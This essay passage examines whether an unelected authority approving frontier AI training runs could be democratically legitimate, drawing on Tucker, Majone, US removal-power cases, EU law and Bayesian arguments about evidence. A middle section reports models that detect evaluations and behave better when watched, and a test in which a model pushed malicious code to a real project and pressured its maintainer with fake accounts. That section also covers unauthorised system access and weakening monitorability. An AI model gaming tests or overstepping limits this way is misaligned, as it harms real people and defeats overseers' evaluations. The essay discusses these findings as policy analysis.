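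Majone concludes that the answer to worries about legitimacy is better accountability, not less independence. But commitment is valuable only if the public will still want what was promised. Breaking a promise to keep inflation low is usually a mistake, while a government that abandons an AI policy after two years might just be acting on what it has learned.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

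Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, shares Majone's view of expertise and commitment but is much stricter about when to delegate. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, he points out that citizens can vote out a failing government but not technocrats. He also observes that commitment problems arise throughout government, so commitment alone would justify delegating nearly everything. His book *Unelected Power* (2018) therefore sets seven conditions for delegation, all of which must be met, and he wants a wide public debate before power is delegated. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions.

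Approving training runs clearly meets one of Tucker's conditions for delegating power to an independent agency, that there is a commitment problem. It half meets another, that society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost. A catastrophe would certainly be a major social cost. Tucker observes that nobody campaigns for more financial crises, and the same is true of AI disasters. But the public must also agree on how much medical or economic progress to give up to lower the risk. Tucker thinks environmental policy lacks this kind of agreement, and AI policy seems closer to environmental policy than to inflation policy.

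#### A goal that outsiders can check

Tucker requires that the legislature be able to specify an unelected agency's goal, and his precepts for designing such agencies add that outsiders must be able to monitor that goal. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) illustrates this with two ways of regulating banks. Anyone with the accounts can check a rule that a bank must hold capital of at least some percentage of its assets, whereas a standard that it must manage its affairs prudently leaves the regulator to decide what prudence means. He writes that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all".

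Voters can check whether a central bank has met its inflation target, because the statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month. Most proposals for approving training runs set no standard that can be checked this way. Belfield, for example, would have regulators stop runs unless assured that the risks are low enough, but gives no figure for how low that is. Under such a standard, regulators could approve or refuse every run, and nobody could show that they had departed from their instructions.

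#### Instruments, oversight and reputation

Tucker also wants confidence that the agency's instruments will work, and a community of outside experts who can judge its performance. A compute veto can stop a large run, at least for some years, but it is much less certain that the members can tell which runs to stop. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight assumes an overseer able to evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable. Recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not be enough to evaluate it. Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI and found that legitimacy was under strain more consistently than the power to correct or halt a system. He made all the ratings himself and presents the pattern as a hypothesis, but the point about tests does not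 depend on them.

The legislature must be able to oversee the agency, and secrecy makes this harder. Money and Banking makes the same criticism of the US Federal Reserve's work on financial stability, where much of the evidence is confidential information about individual banks. A compute authority would have the same problem with developers' code and data. Legislators could examine these in closed sessions, as intelligence committees do, but voters would have to trust the legislators as well as the agency.

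Tucker's last condition concerns the members' motives. Because they have no election to win, he relies on their wish for esteem from the public and their profession to keep them committed to the goal. This may work for central bankers, whose peers mostly admire low inflation. But an AI expert's peers include many people whose companies want approvals and some whose organisations want no approvals at all, so the wish for esteem could bias a member towards approving or refusing, depending on whose esteem they wanted.

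#### Choices that belong to elected politicians

The hardest condition to meet is that the agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and loses, or shift political power. Refusing a training run can move a great deal of business from one company to another, and approving one might give a single company or country abilities that nobody else has for a year.

Central banks also redistribute money, since a rise in interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers. Defenders of their independence reply that this is a side effect of pursuing a goal the legislature chose. The same reply would apply to the market share a developer loses when its training run is refused, but not to the trade-off between danger and benefit, because the approving body's members would be making that trade-off each time they voted.

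The invented authority does better on Tucker's precepts for how to build an agency, which include a voting committee of equal members, long staggered terms and secure funding. He would also have two elected bodies share the appointments, so that no single politician can pack the committee. But good design does not make up for the wrong job. Tucker thinks Congress went too far in creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, partly because of its single director and vague objectives. A compute authority with seven members and equally vague objectives would avoid only the first of these problems.

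### Letting the legislature set the risk

The legislature could decide how much risk the public should tolerate, leaving the authority to decide only whether a given run exceeds that level. Elected politicians would choose the values and experts would make the technical judgement. Tucker has suggested something similar for finance, a legal limit on how often the public should expect a serious crisis. The Netherlands did this for floods in 2017, when its Water Act set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of the main dykes. Engineers work out whether a dyke meets its limit.

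Suppose the statute said that the chance of a run leading to an accident that killed more than 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Legislators would also need to consider the number of runs. The authority receives ten applications a year, so it could approve 80 runs in one eight-year term. If every run were exactly at the limit and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such accident would be 7.7%. A legislature that would accept only a 1% chance in ten years would have to set the limit at 1 in 10,000 per run. Ordinary voters can follow this argument and disagree about how much risk to accept, which makes the limit a good question for an election.

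The authority's half of the work is the difficult part. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and can test the soil in a dyke, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by training runs, and informed people disagree widely about how likely one is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports a discussion among 22 forecasters and experts, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

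These forecasts cover a century of AI rather than a single run, but a committee's members would disagree in the same way. If four of the seven members put the risk of a particular run at 1 in 100,000 and the other three put it at 1 in 100, the committee would approve the run by four votes to three. But the average of their estimates is about 1 in 230, more than four times the legal limit, so if they had agreed to act on the average, they would have had to refuse. All seven would have applied the same limit honestly, and the outcome would have depended on a method of combining opinions that the legislature never chose.

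The authority's accident record could not show later who was right about the risk. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per run and the authority approved ten runs a year, it would probably see no accident for decades. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 runs without an accident, which would take three centuries. So a numerical risk limit in a statute can look like Tucker's monitorable goal without being one, unlike an inflation target, which works because people can measure inflation.

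A legislature could go further and decide what should happen when the experts disagree. It might require six votes out of seven to approve a run, so that any two members who thought the limit exceeded could stop it. Such a rule determines whether doubt counts against the public or the developer, and legislators are entitled to make that choice. They could also replace the probability with conditions that anyone can check, such as a named level of security or a list of tests that a partly trained model must not pass. These conditions would leave the members little discretion, but developers would learn to satisfy their wording without serving their purpose, and the conditions would not cover unforeseen dangers.

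These measures give voters more control over the authority than an instruction simply to keep people safe, and the statute should contain some of them. They still leave the members with far more discretion than a central bank has over its target. Legislators may also prefer a vague instruction. Tucker thinks Congress has strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, and politicians who never specify a tolerable number of deaths avoid criticism for choosing the wrong number.

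### Who has no say

Voters would not have elected any of the seven members. That isn't a strong objection by itself, because they don't elect federal judges or cabinet secretaries either. Voters authorise the office, and the person who holds it gets their authority from the office. But a judge mostly applies law made by others. The members of a compute authority with a vague statute would make the law as they went, and their authority from voters would extend only as far as the legislature's instructions.

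People in other countries have a better complaint. The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a model that helped someone start a pandemic would also harm people elsewhere. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) showed that, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, the principle taken literally would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

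Some theorists therefore prefer to give a say only to those who must obey a decision. An American licence would bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so foreigners would have no claim to a say. This simple rule seems wrong for a risk that people abroad would fully share and could not refuse.

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that AI governance should not be judged only by whether it prevents bad outcomes. They hold that it should be global in scope and needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, and they conclude that much of what exists falls short. By their standard, a national compute authority would also fall short, however well its members judged. A treaty body would cover more of the people affected, but it would lengthen the chain between voters and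 members, since voters would choose governments, which would choose delegates, who would choose the members. It would also include governments that nobody freely elected.

The principle applies more strongly to wrongful approvals, which could kill people everywhere, than to wrongful refusals, which mainly harm the developer, its investors and the people who would have used the model. A country could therefore let other states object to an approval but not demand one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close, since American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse a run, but it would not give the rest of the world that right. Without any authority, a company's managers would decide, and people abroad have even less influence over them.

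Regulatory capture is a separate worry. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want and shape it to their own benefit. The invented authority would be easy to capture because the companies it judges pay its costs, know more than it does about their own models, and employ many of the people qualified to sit on it. A member could expect to look for work at 55 or 60, and the obvious employers would be former applicants. Insulation would then protect a captured member from an elected minister, the one person who might want to remove them.

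Politicians are open to capture too, through donations, friendships and the wish to have a national champion. In June 2026, some people suspected the US government of punishing a company it disliked. It would have been harder to use a regulator for that if the government couldn't dismiss its members. Protecting members from dismissal makes them harder for politicians to control, but it also makes capture by industry harder to correct. The statute could reduce the risk of industry capture by setting fixed fees that are payable whatever the decision, and by barring members from working for a developer for some years after they leave. A long ban would put off good candidates, so the legislature would also have to pay members well.

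### Dismissal and delegation in US law

All this assumes that a legislature may insulate an authority. The US Congress thought it could for about ninety years. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with competition and consumer protection. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and therefore not part of the President's executive power.

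In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC was much like the invented authority, with five commissioners on seven-year terms whom a president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. By that test, an authority that refused a company permission to train would be exercising executive power.

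Chief Justice Roberts's argument concerns input legitimacy. If the President controls everyone who executes the law, he wrote, people know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He added that agencies independent of the President are still subject to politics because they tend to fall under the influence of Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice. Roberts is right that voters can identify the President more easily than a commissioner. But they choose a president on dozens of issues at once, so he learns little from an election about how they want him to handle a particular training run.

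The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day by five votes to four, the Court let its governors keep their protection from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which were not under full presidential control. A compute authority has no comparable precedent. Congress could not simply place it in the Federal Reserve either, because the majority said that Congress may not give the Fed regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (Jones Day, 2026).

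*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions that wield executive power from dismissal without cause. If Congress created the hypothetical authority anyway, a court would probably strike out only that protection, as the Supreme Court has done before. The President could then dismiss at will the people who hold a veto over AI development. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress might need enough votes to override a presidential veto to take such powers back. The bill's sponsors could guard against this with a clause ending the authority's veto if its members lost their protection.

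Congress could also use procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes. Because runs above the threshold need the body's approval, a president could stop them all on his own by dismissing its seven members. To get a run approved, he would need four members willing to vote for it, and the Senate could decline to confirm replacements. But a sitting member who wanted to keep the job might vote as the president wished without anyone being dismissed.

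Another lawful option would be to insulate the advice from politics and leave the decision to a politician. The Court distinguished executive power from investigative and informative work, so seven protected experts could probably examine each run and publish a finding, while the Commerce Secretary kept the veto. This arrangement would lack the commitment that Majone wanted, but a Secretary who approved a run against a published warning would have to explain why. The ruling covers only federal officers, so a state could still insulate its own authority unless Congress overrode the state.

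### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

EU law permits officials whom politicians cannot dismiss. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law by keeping some of its data-protection authorities under state supervision. Germany had argued that democracy required the supervision, but the Court answered that a parliament could still define the authorities' powers, take part in appointing their heads and require reports from them. The Court thus accepted that democratic authority could come mostly from parliament delegating power, with little control over how it was used.

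EU law limits how much discretion an agency may have, a rule that goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 case about the EU's forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community. The Community's executive had let two private bodies run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal, and a steel company challenged the scheme's charges. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that judges can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate would then be making policy for which the institution is responsible.

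The Court has since applied this more generously. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban certain trades in an emergency, because the legislation set precise conditions and judges could review the ban. Where an agency's judgement is broader, the EU has tended to require political approval. The Single Resolution Board plans how to wind up failing banks, but the Court confirmed in 2024 that its plan has legal force only once the Commission endorses it. Majone (2000) wanted to give independent European agencies more power, because he thought the Commission was becoming too political to make credible commitments.

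An EU agency that approved training runs under a standard such as "acceptably safe" would probably have more discretion than EU law allows. The legislation would have to set detailed criteria or give the Commission the final decision. A legislated limit on risk would therefore help an EU authority by reducing how much its members decide for themselves, but it would not protect members of a US authority from dismissal. The European Central Bank is exempt from the EU's restriction on discretion because member states created it by treaty, and a compute authority with the same freedom would need a treaty too.

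## Can the authority justify itself by its results?

An authority with weak ties to voters could still claim that its good work justifies its power. Scharpf (2003) argues in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that the more a policy threatens people's lives, freedom or property, the better the reasons they need to accept it. A compute authority's mistakes could cause both deaths and large financial losses, so it would need very good results that the public could see.

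### Why inflation is easier to judge

Central banks are the usual example of unelected bodies that justify themselves by results. The Bank of England has an inflation target of 2%, and if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it, the governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why. Keeping interest rates too low pushes inflation above the target and keeping them too high pushes it below, so people can see either mistake in one published number, usually within two or three years.

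Even this evidence is imperfect. UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022 after energy prices jumped. Economists disagree about how much of it the Bank of England could have prevented, but the public could see that something had gone wrong.

Suppose a good central bank keeps inflation within a percentage point of its target in 80% of quarters and a poor one does so in 50%. People start out thinking their bank is equally likely to be either kind, and over the next four years inflation is within a point of the target in 13 quarters out of 16. The probability that the bank is good then rises to about 97%. Quarters are not independent, so a careful estimate would take more than four years of data, but not several decades.

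A legislature's power to overrule an independent agency is of little use unless voters can tell how the agency is doing.

### What a refusal leaves behind

If the invented authority refuses the run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the model never exists, so nobody can test it. The refusal may have deprived the developer and the public of a harmless, valuable model, but the developer could never prove this, and the authority could never prove that the model would have been dangerous.

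Other bodies that approve or refuse applications can sometimes check whether they were right to withhold approval. A bank that turns down loan applicants can lend to a few of them at random and see how many repay. Drug regulators can look at what happens in countries where a drug is already on sale. When doctors in other countries linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in 1961, Americans learned that their Food and Drug Administration had been right to hold up the drug. A compute authority couldn't let a few suspect runs through at random, and if another country allowed a run that it had refused, a disaster there could reach everyone.

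Some evidence about whether a refusal was right may arrive late, once better algorithms let developers train a similar model below the threshold and people see what it does. But defences may also have improved by then, so a harmless model in 2032 would not prove that a refusal in 2027 had been wrong.

Members of the authority have a reason to refuse when in doubt, because a wrongful approval can lead to deaths and a public inquiry, while a wrongful refusal leads to a complaint from the company that nobody can verify. If the public judged the authority only by the number of accidents, it could achieve a perfect record by refusing every application.

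### Ten clean years

Approvals leave more evidence than refusals, but still very little. The table below compares a careful authority with a lax one, using assumed numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Applications a year | 10 |
| Share of applications that are dangerous | 2% |
| Share of dangerous runs that a careful authority approves by mistake | 10% |
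| Share of dangerous runs that a lax authority approves by mistake | 50% |
| Share of approved dangerous runs that do visible harm | 50% |

The chance that an application ends in visible harm is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001 under the careful authority and 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 under the lax one. Each authority receives 100 applications in ten years, so the chance of a decade without visible harm is 0.999^100 = 0.905 for the careful authority and 0.995^100 = 0.606 for the lax one.

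Suppose voters begin by thinking that their authority is equally likely to be careful or lax, and ten years pass without visible harm. A careful authority has a 90.5% chance of such a decade and a lax one has a 60.6% chance, so by Bayes' rule the probability that theirs is careful rises only to 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.606), or about 60%. The record is weak evidence because, on average, only two of the 100 applications are dangerous, and there is a 13% chance that none of them is.

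A single accident has a much larger effect. The chance of exactly one visible harm in ten years is 0.091 under the careful authority and 0.304 under the lax one, so one accident lowers the probability that the authority is careful to about 23%. Yet a careful authority has a 9.5% chance of at least one such accident in a decade, so roughly one in ten would look lax through bad luck. It would take about 400 clean applications, or 40 years' worth, to offset one accident. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build, and in this example that would be true even if the public reasoned perfectly.

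To be 95% confident that the authority is careful, voters would need odds of 19 to 1. Each clean application multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.995, or about 1.004, so they would need 734 consecutive clean applications, which would take 73 years. By then every seat would have changed hands about nine times, so the members relying on the record would not be the ones who earned it. That is still fewer than the 3,000 accident-free runs needed to show that the risk per run is below 1 in 1,000, because here voters only have to decide which of two known error rates the authority has.

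The share of dangerous applications has the greatest effect on the result. The next table changes only that assumption.

| Share of applications that are dangerous | Probability that the authority is careful after ten clean years | Clean applications needed for 95% confidence | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 51% | 7,359 | 736 |
| 2% | 60% | 734 | 73 |
| 20% | 98% | 72 | 7 |

If a fifth of applications are dangerous, voters learn quickly from the authority's record, but only because disasters are common. Even the careful authority would have a 63% chance of at least one visible harm in ten years. If disasters are rare, as everyone hopes, voters can learn almost nothing from the record.

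Comparing the careful authority with one that approved everything helps less. Ten clean years would raise the probability of having the careful one to only 71%, and reaching 95% would still take 33 years. The number of applications might not grow with the industry either, because Belfield proposes raising the threshold over time so that it covers only a small number of systems.

The accident record also doesn't show wrongful refusals. Suppose the careful authority refuses nine in ten dangerous runs but also one in ten safe runs. Over a decade it would refuse about two dangerous runs and ten safe ones. Five out of six refusals would be mistakes, but the accident record would look just as clean. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of AI systems that "perform yet lack legitimacy". An authority could end up in the same position if nobody could tell its good work from luck.

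### Planting dangerous applications

An authority that cannot wait 73 years could let auditors test it with applications whose correct outcome they already know. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office did this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007. They invented a company, applied for a licence to handle radioactive materials and received a real one within 28 days. They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew that application after officials said they would visit the site.

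Blind audits produce evidence much faster than accidents do. In the example, a careful authority catches 90% of dangerous applications and a lax one 50%, so each planted application that the authority catches multiplies the odds that it is careful by 1.8. Five catches in a row would raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 95%, which would take two and a half years at two planted applications a year. Even with one miss in ten, the probability would reach about 98%. Auditors could also measure wrongful refusals directly by disguising a run already known to be safe and submitting it as new.

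Planting a fake training run is much harder than inventing a company with a postal address. So few companies can carry out a frontier run that the authority's staff would know them all, and the staff would expect to see the data centre. A real developer would therefore have to submit a realistic plan with a flaw that the auditors had inserted, such as training data on making pathogens, and keep the test secret.

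Members would also suspect a test. Ten real applications a year include an average of 0.2 dangerous ones, so if auditors planted two each year, ten out of every eleven dangerous applications would be planted. A member who found something alarming could reasonably guess that it was a test and refuse the application without worrying about harming a real company. The audit would then make members look firmer with real applicants than they are.

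Planted applications can only contain dangers that auditors have thought of. A good catch rate would show that staff read the files and are willing to refuse a powerful company, but staff might still miss a new kind of danger.

### Forecasts that outsiders can score

Members could also stake their reputations on predictions. Before each vote, they would write down probabilities for events that will be settled within about a year, such as the finished model passing a named test of hacking ability or being stolen. Ten questions on each of nine approved runs a year would produce 90 scored forecasts.

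A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Over a few years, outsiders could learn which of the authority's members predict well and whether the members predict better than the developers.

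The scores would be little help in judging how well members predict disasters. In the divided committee described earlier, some members thought a run was a thousand times more dangerous than the others did, but if no disaster follows, all seven score almost exactly zero. A member who forecasts test results well may also be better at judging the risk of disaster, but that is a guess.

Scoring also requires numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the company did not intend, runs unnoticed through its models. It calls other possibilities "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Nobody can show that such a phrase was wrong unless the company has first agreed what probability it stands for. An authority could make applicants give figures, and could score the applicants too.

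### How far anyone can trust the tests

Many of these forecasts would be about the results of model tests. The authority would also rely on tests of the partly trained model when deciding whether to release the next part of a developer's computing allowance. The careful authority's 10% error rate depends on evidence good enough to expose nine dangerous runs in ten. If dangerous models look safe in tests, careful members will approve them too, and their record will resemble the lax authority's.

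The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has studied this problem most closely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models in simulations where each worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell a simulation from real use.

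Newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found that it suspected a test without writing this down in about 29% of transcripts.

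A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the effect on its behaviour matters more than the suspicion. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave almost no indication of the effect's size or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

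*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the pattern holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises will make it look safer than it is, and the authority will tend towards wrongful approvals.

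Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. An authority relying on those tests would tend to refuse training runs it should approve. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A wrong description had the opposite effect from a right one. This may partly explain peralice's result, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark was for. Either way, the authority could not correct the scores by marking every model down by a fixed amount.

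Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, though nobody came to harm.

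One could excuse the model if it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

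XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. The hypothetical authority would have to vote on the next training run without knowing which explanation is right.

Testing is also risky. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A compute authority that had to stop testing for two months would either delay every applicant or vote with less evidence.

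### Watching the runs it approved

After approving a run, the authority could check what the developer and the model do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists properties that outsiders can verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer uses, where the chips are, where the training data came from and whether the developer followed the agreed safety tests. Each year the authority could publish how many developers had kept to their conditions. Voters could check that figure as easily as an inflation rate, though it would measure compliance rather than safety. The board warns that present techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings.

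Watching the finished model at work is harder. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew partly on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". An authority that published a count of alarms would therefore risk reporting fewer alarms as an improvement when its monitors were simply catching less.

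#### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more evidence. If ten near misses occurred for every visible harm, and the authority heard about all of them, seven years without a near miss would be as convincing as 73 years without a disaster.

An authority may not hear about every near miss. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a fourth case, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as severe. The number of known near misses therefore depends partly on how thoroughly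 a company searches, so an authority that received few reports might be careful or might be uninformed.

Near misses also have several causes. Anthropic's four cases all happened in tests run by the same outside partner, whose faulty setup had connected the models to the open internet. The cases are evidence about both the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, and the partner's work, but a compute authority would have approved only the models.

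Companies will report more if honesty is less risky for them. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates pilots and airlines. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes also get some protection from penalties. A developer would hesitate to report its mistakes to the body that votes on its next training run, so a separate office should receive the reports and pass on what it learns.

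That office would need rights that outside reviewers now lack. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. But a public authority could not show that it gets good results if the companies it regulates were free to withhold the evidence.

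### Good results for whom?

Even perfect evidence would not settle which results are good. Scharpf summarises Majone's view that EU regulation needs little democratic justification as long as it makes the economy more efficient without damaging anyone's important interests. Scharpf replies that losers are easy to find, since opening state monopolies to competition helped many consumers but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. The losers are more obvious with training runs, whether the authority approves or refuses them.

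In an experiment by Engel and his colleagues, participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it as a tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could give up some income to gain influence over which organisations received the money, and they paid more for more influence. But most of them correctly expected that others would choose organisations they liked too. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred. Giving away a small tax in a laboratory is very different from accepting a risk of disaster, but the finding suggests that a compute authority's results will win over mainly people who already wanted them.

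Whose gains and losses an authority counts can change its decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a safe run is worth $10 billion to the public and a dangerous one is worth nothing. If 2% of runs are dangerous and half of those cause a disaster, approving an application without examining it brings an expected benefit of $9.8 billion and a 1% chance of disaster. Approval is worthwhile if the disaster would cost less than $980 billion. If three quarters of the damage would fall on other countries while all the benefit stayed at home, an authority that counted only its own citizens would accept disasters of up to $3.9 trillion. If a disaster would cost $2 trillion, the national authority would therefore approve a run that an international one would refuse.

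These sums leave out the value of a life and who receives the $10 billion, and the statute would have to settle both. An authority whose goal was growth could point to the models it had approved, which the public can see and use, while one whose goal was safety could point only to harms that hadn't happened.

Rivalry between states makes the results of refusing a run even harder to judge. A refusal may lose an advantage without improving safety if it leads a rival to train a similar model first, but it may help to prevent a race if the rival would have stopped too. Scharpf suggests that reasonable voters can expect an international agreement only to leave them better off than they would have been without it. Applying that standard to an agreement on training runs requires estimating what a rival government would have done, and neither side is likely to publish its plans.

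The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that reliable checks by governments on each other's computing power could reduce the danger of a race. Checking each other's models would be harder. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. Checks on computing power would let each government confirm that the other had kept its training runs below an agreed size, but each would have much less reason to believe the other's test results.

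## Can fair procedure justify the authority?

Results would come too slowly to show whether the authority deserved its power, but outsiders could check within weeks how it had reached a decision and judge it by Schmidt's five criteria for good procedure. A developer also has more reason to accept a refusal if the authority explains it and lets the developer respond.

### Efficacy

Efficacy means that the procedure produces decisions, and does so in time. Schmidt's examples include EU unanimity rules, which let any one government block the rest. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) put efficacy in a footnote because they consider it mainly technical. That makes sense in a study of EU consultation, but no training run can start without four yes votes from the compute authority, so the authority can block a run simply by not reading the application.

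Delay is expensive. The developer in the example plans to use 100,000 H100 chips. If each rents for $2 an hour, leaving them idle for 30 days would waste $144 million, minus whatever the developer could earn by using them for other work. The statute should therefore set a deadline, perhaps 90 days from a complete application. With ten applications a year, the authority would have two or three under review at a time. It could publish how many days each review took, how often staff paused the deadline to ask for more documents, and how long any seat stayed vacant.

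The main obstacle is staffing, since the people best able to judge frontier safety cases can usually earn far more at the companies that write them. An understaffed authority will miss deadlines, so the statute has to say what happens when it does. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting more documents than the staff could review, while automatic refusal would penalize developers for the authority's failure. A better rule would keep the run on hold but let the developer ask an appeal tribunal to order a vote within two weeks.

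### Accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People use the word for almost anything good about a government, but this narrower meaning can be tested.

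Bovens insists on the last element because, without possible consequences, the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum can also impose them, as when an auditor exposes mismanagement and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

His definition excludes two things that agencies often call accountability. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to read them and ask questions. Consultation before a decision does not count either, because accountability comes afterwards.

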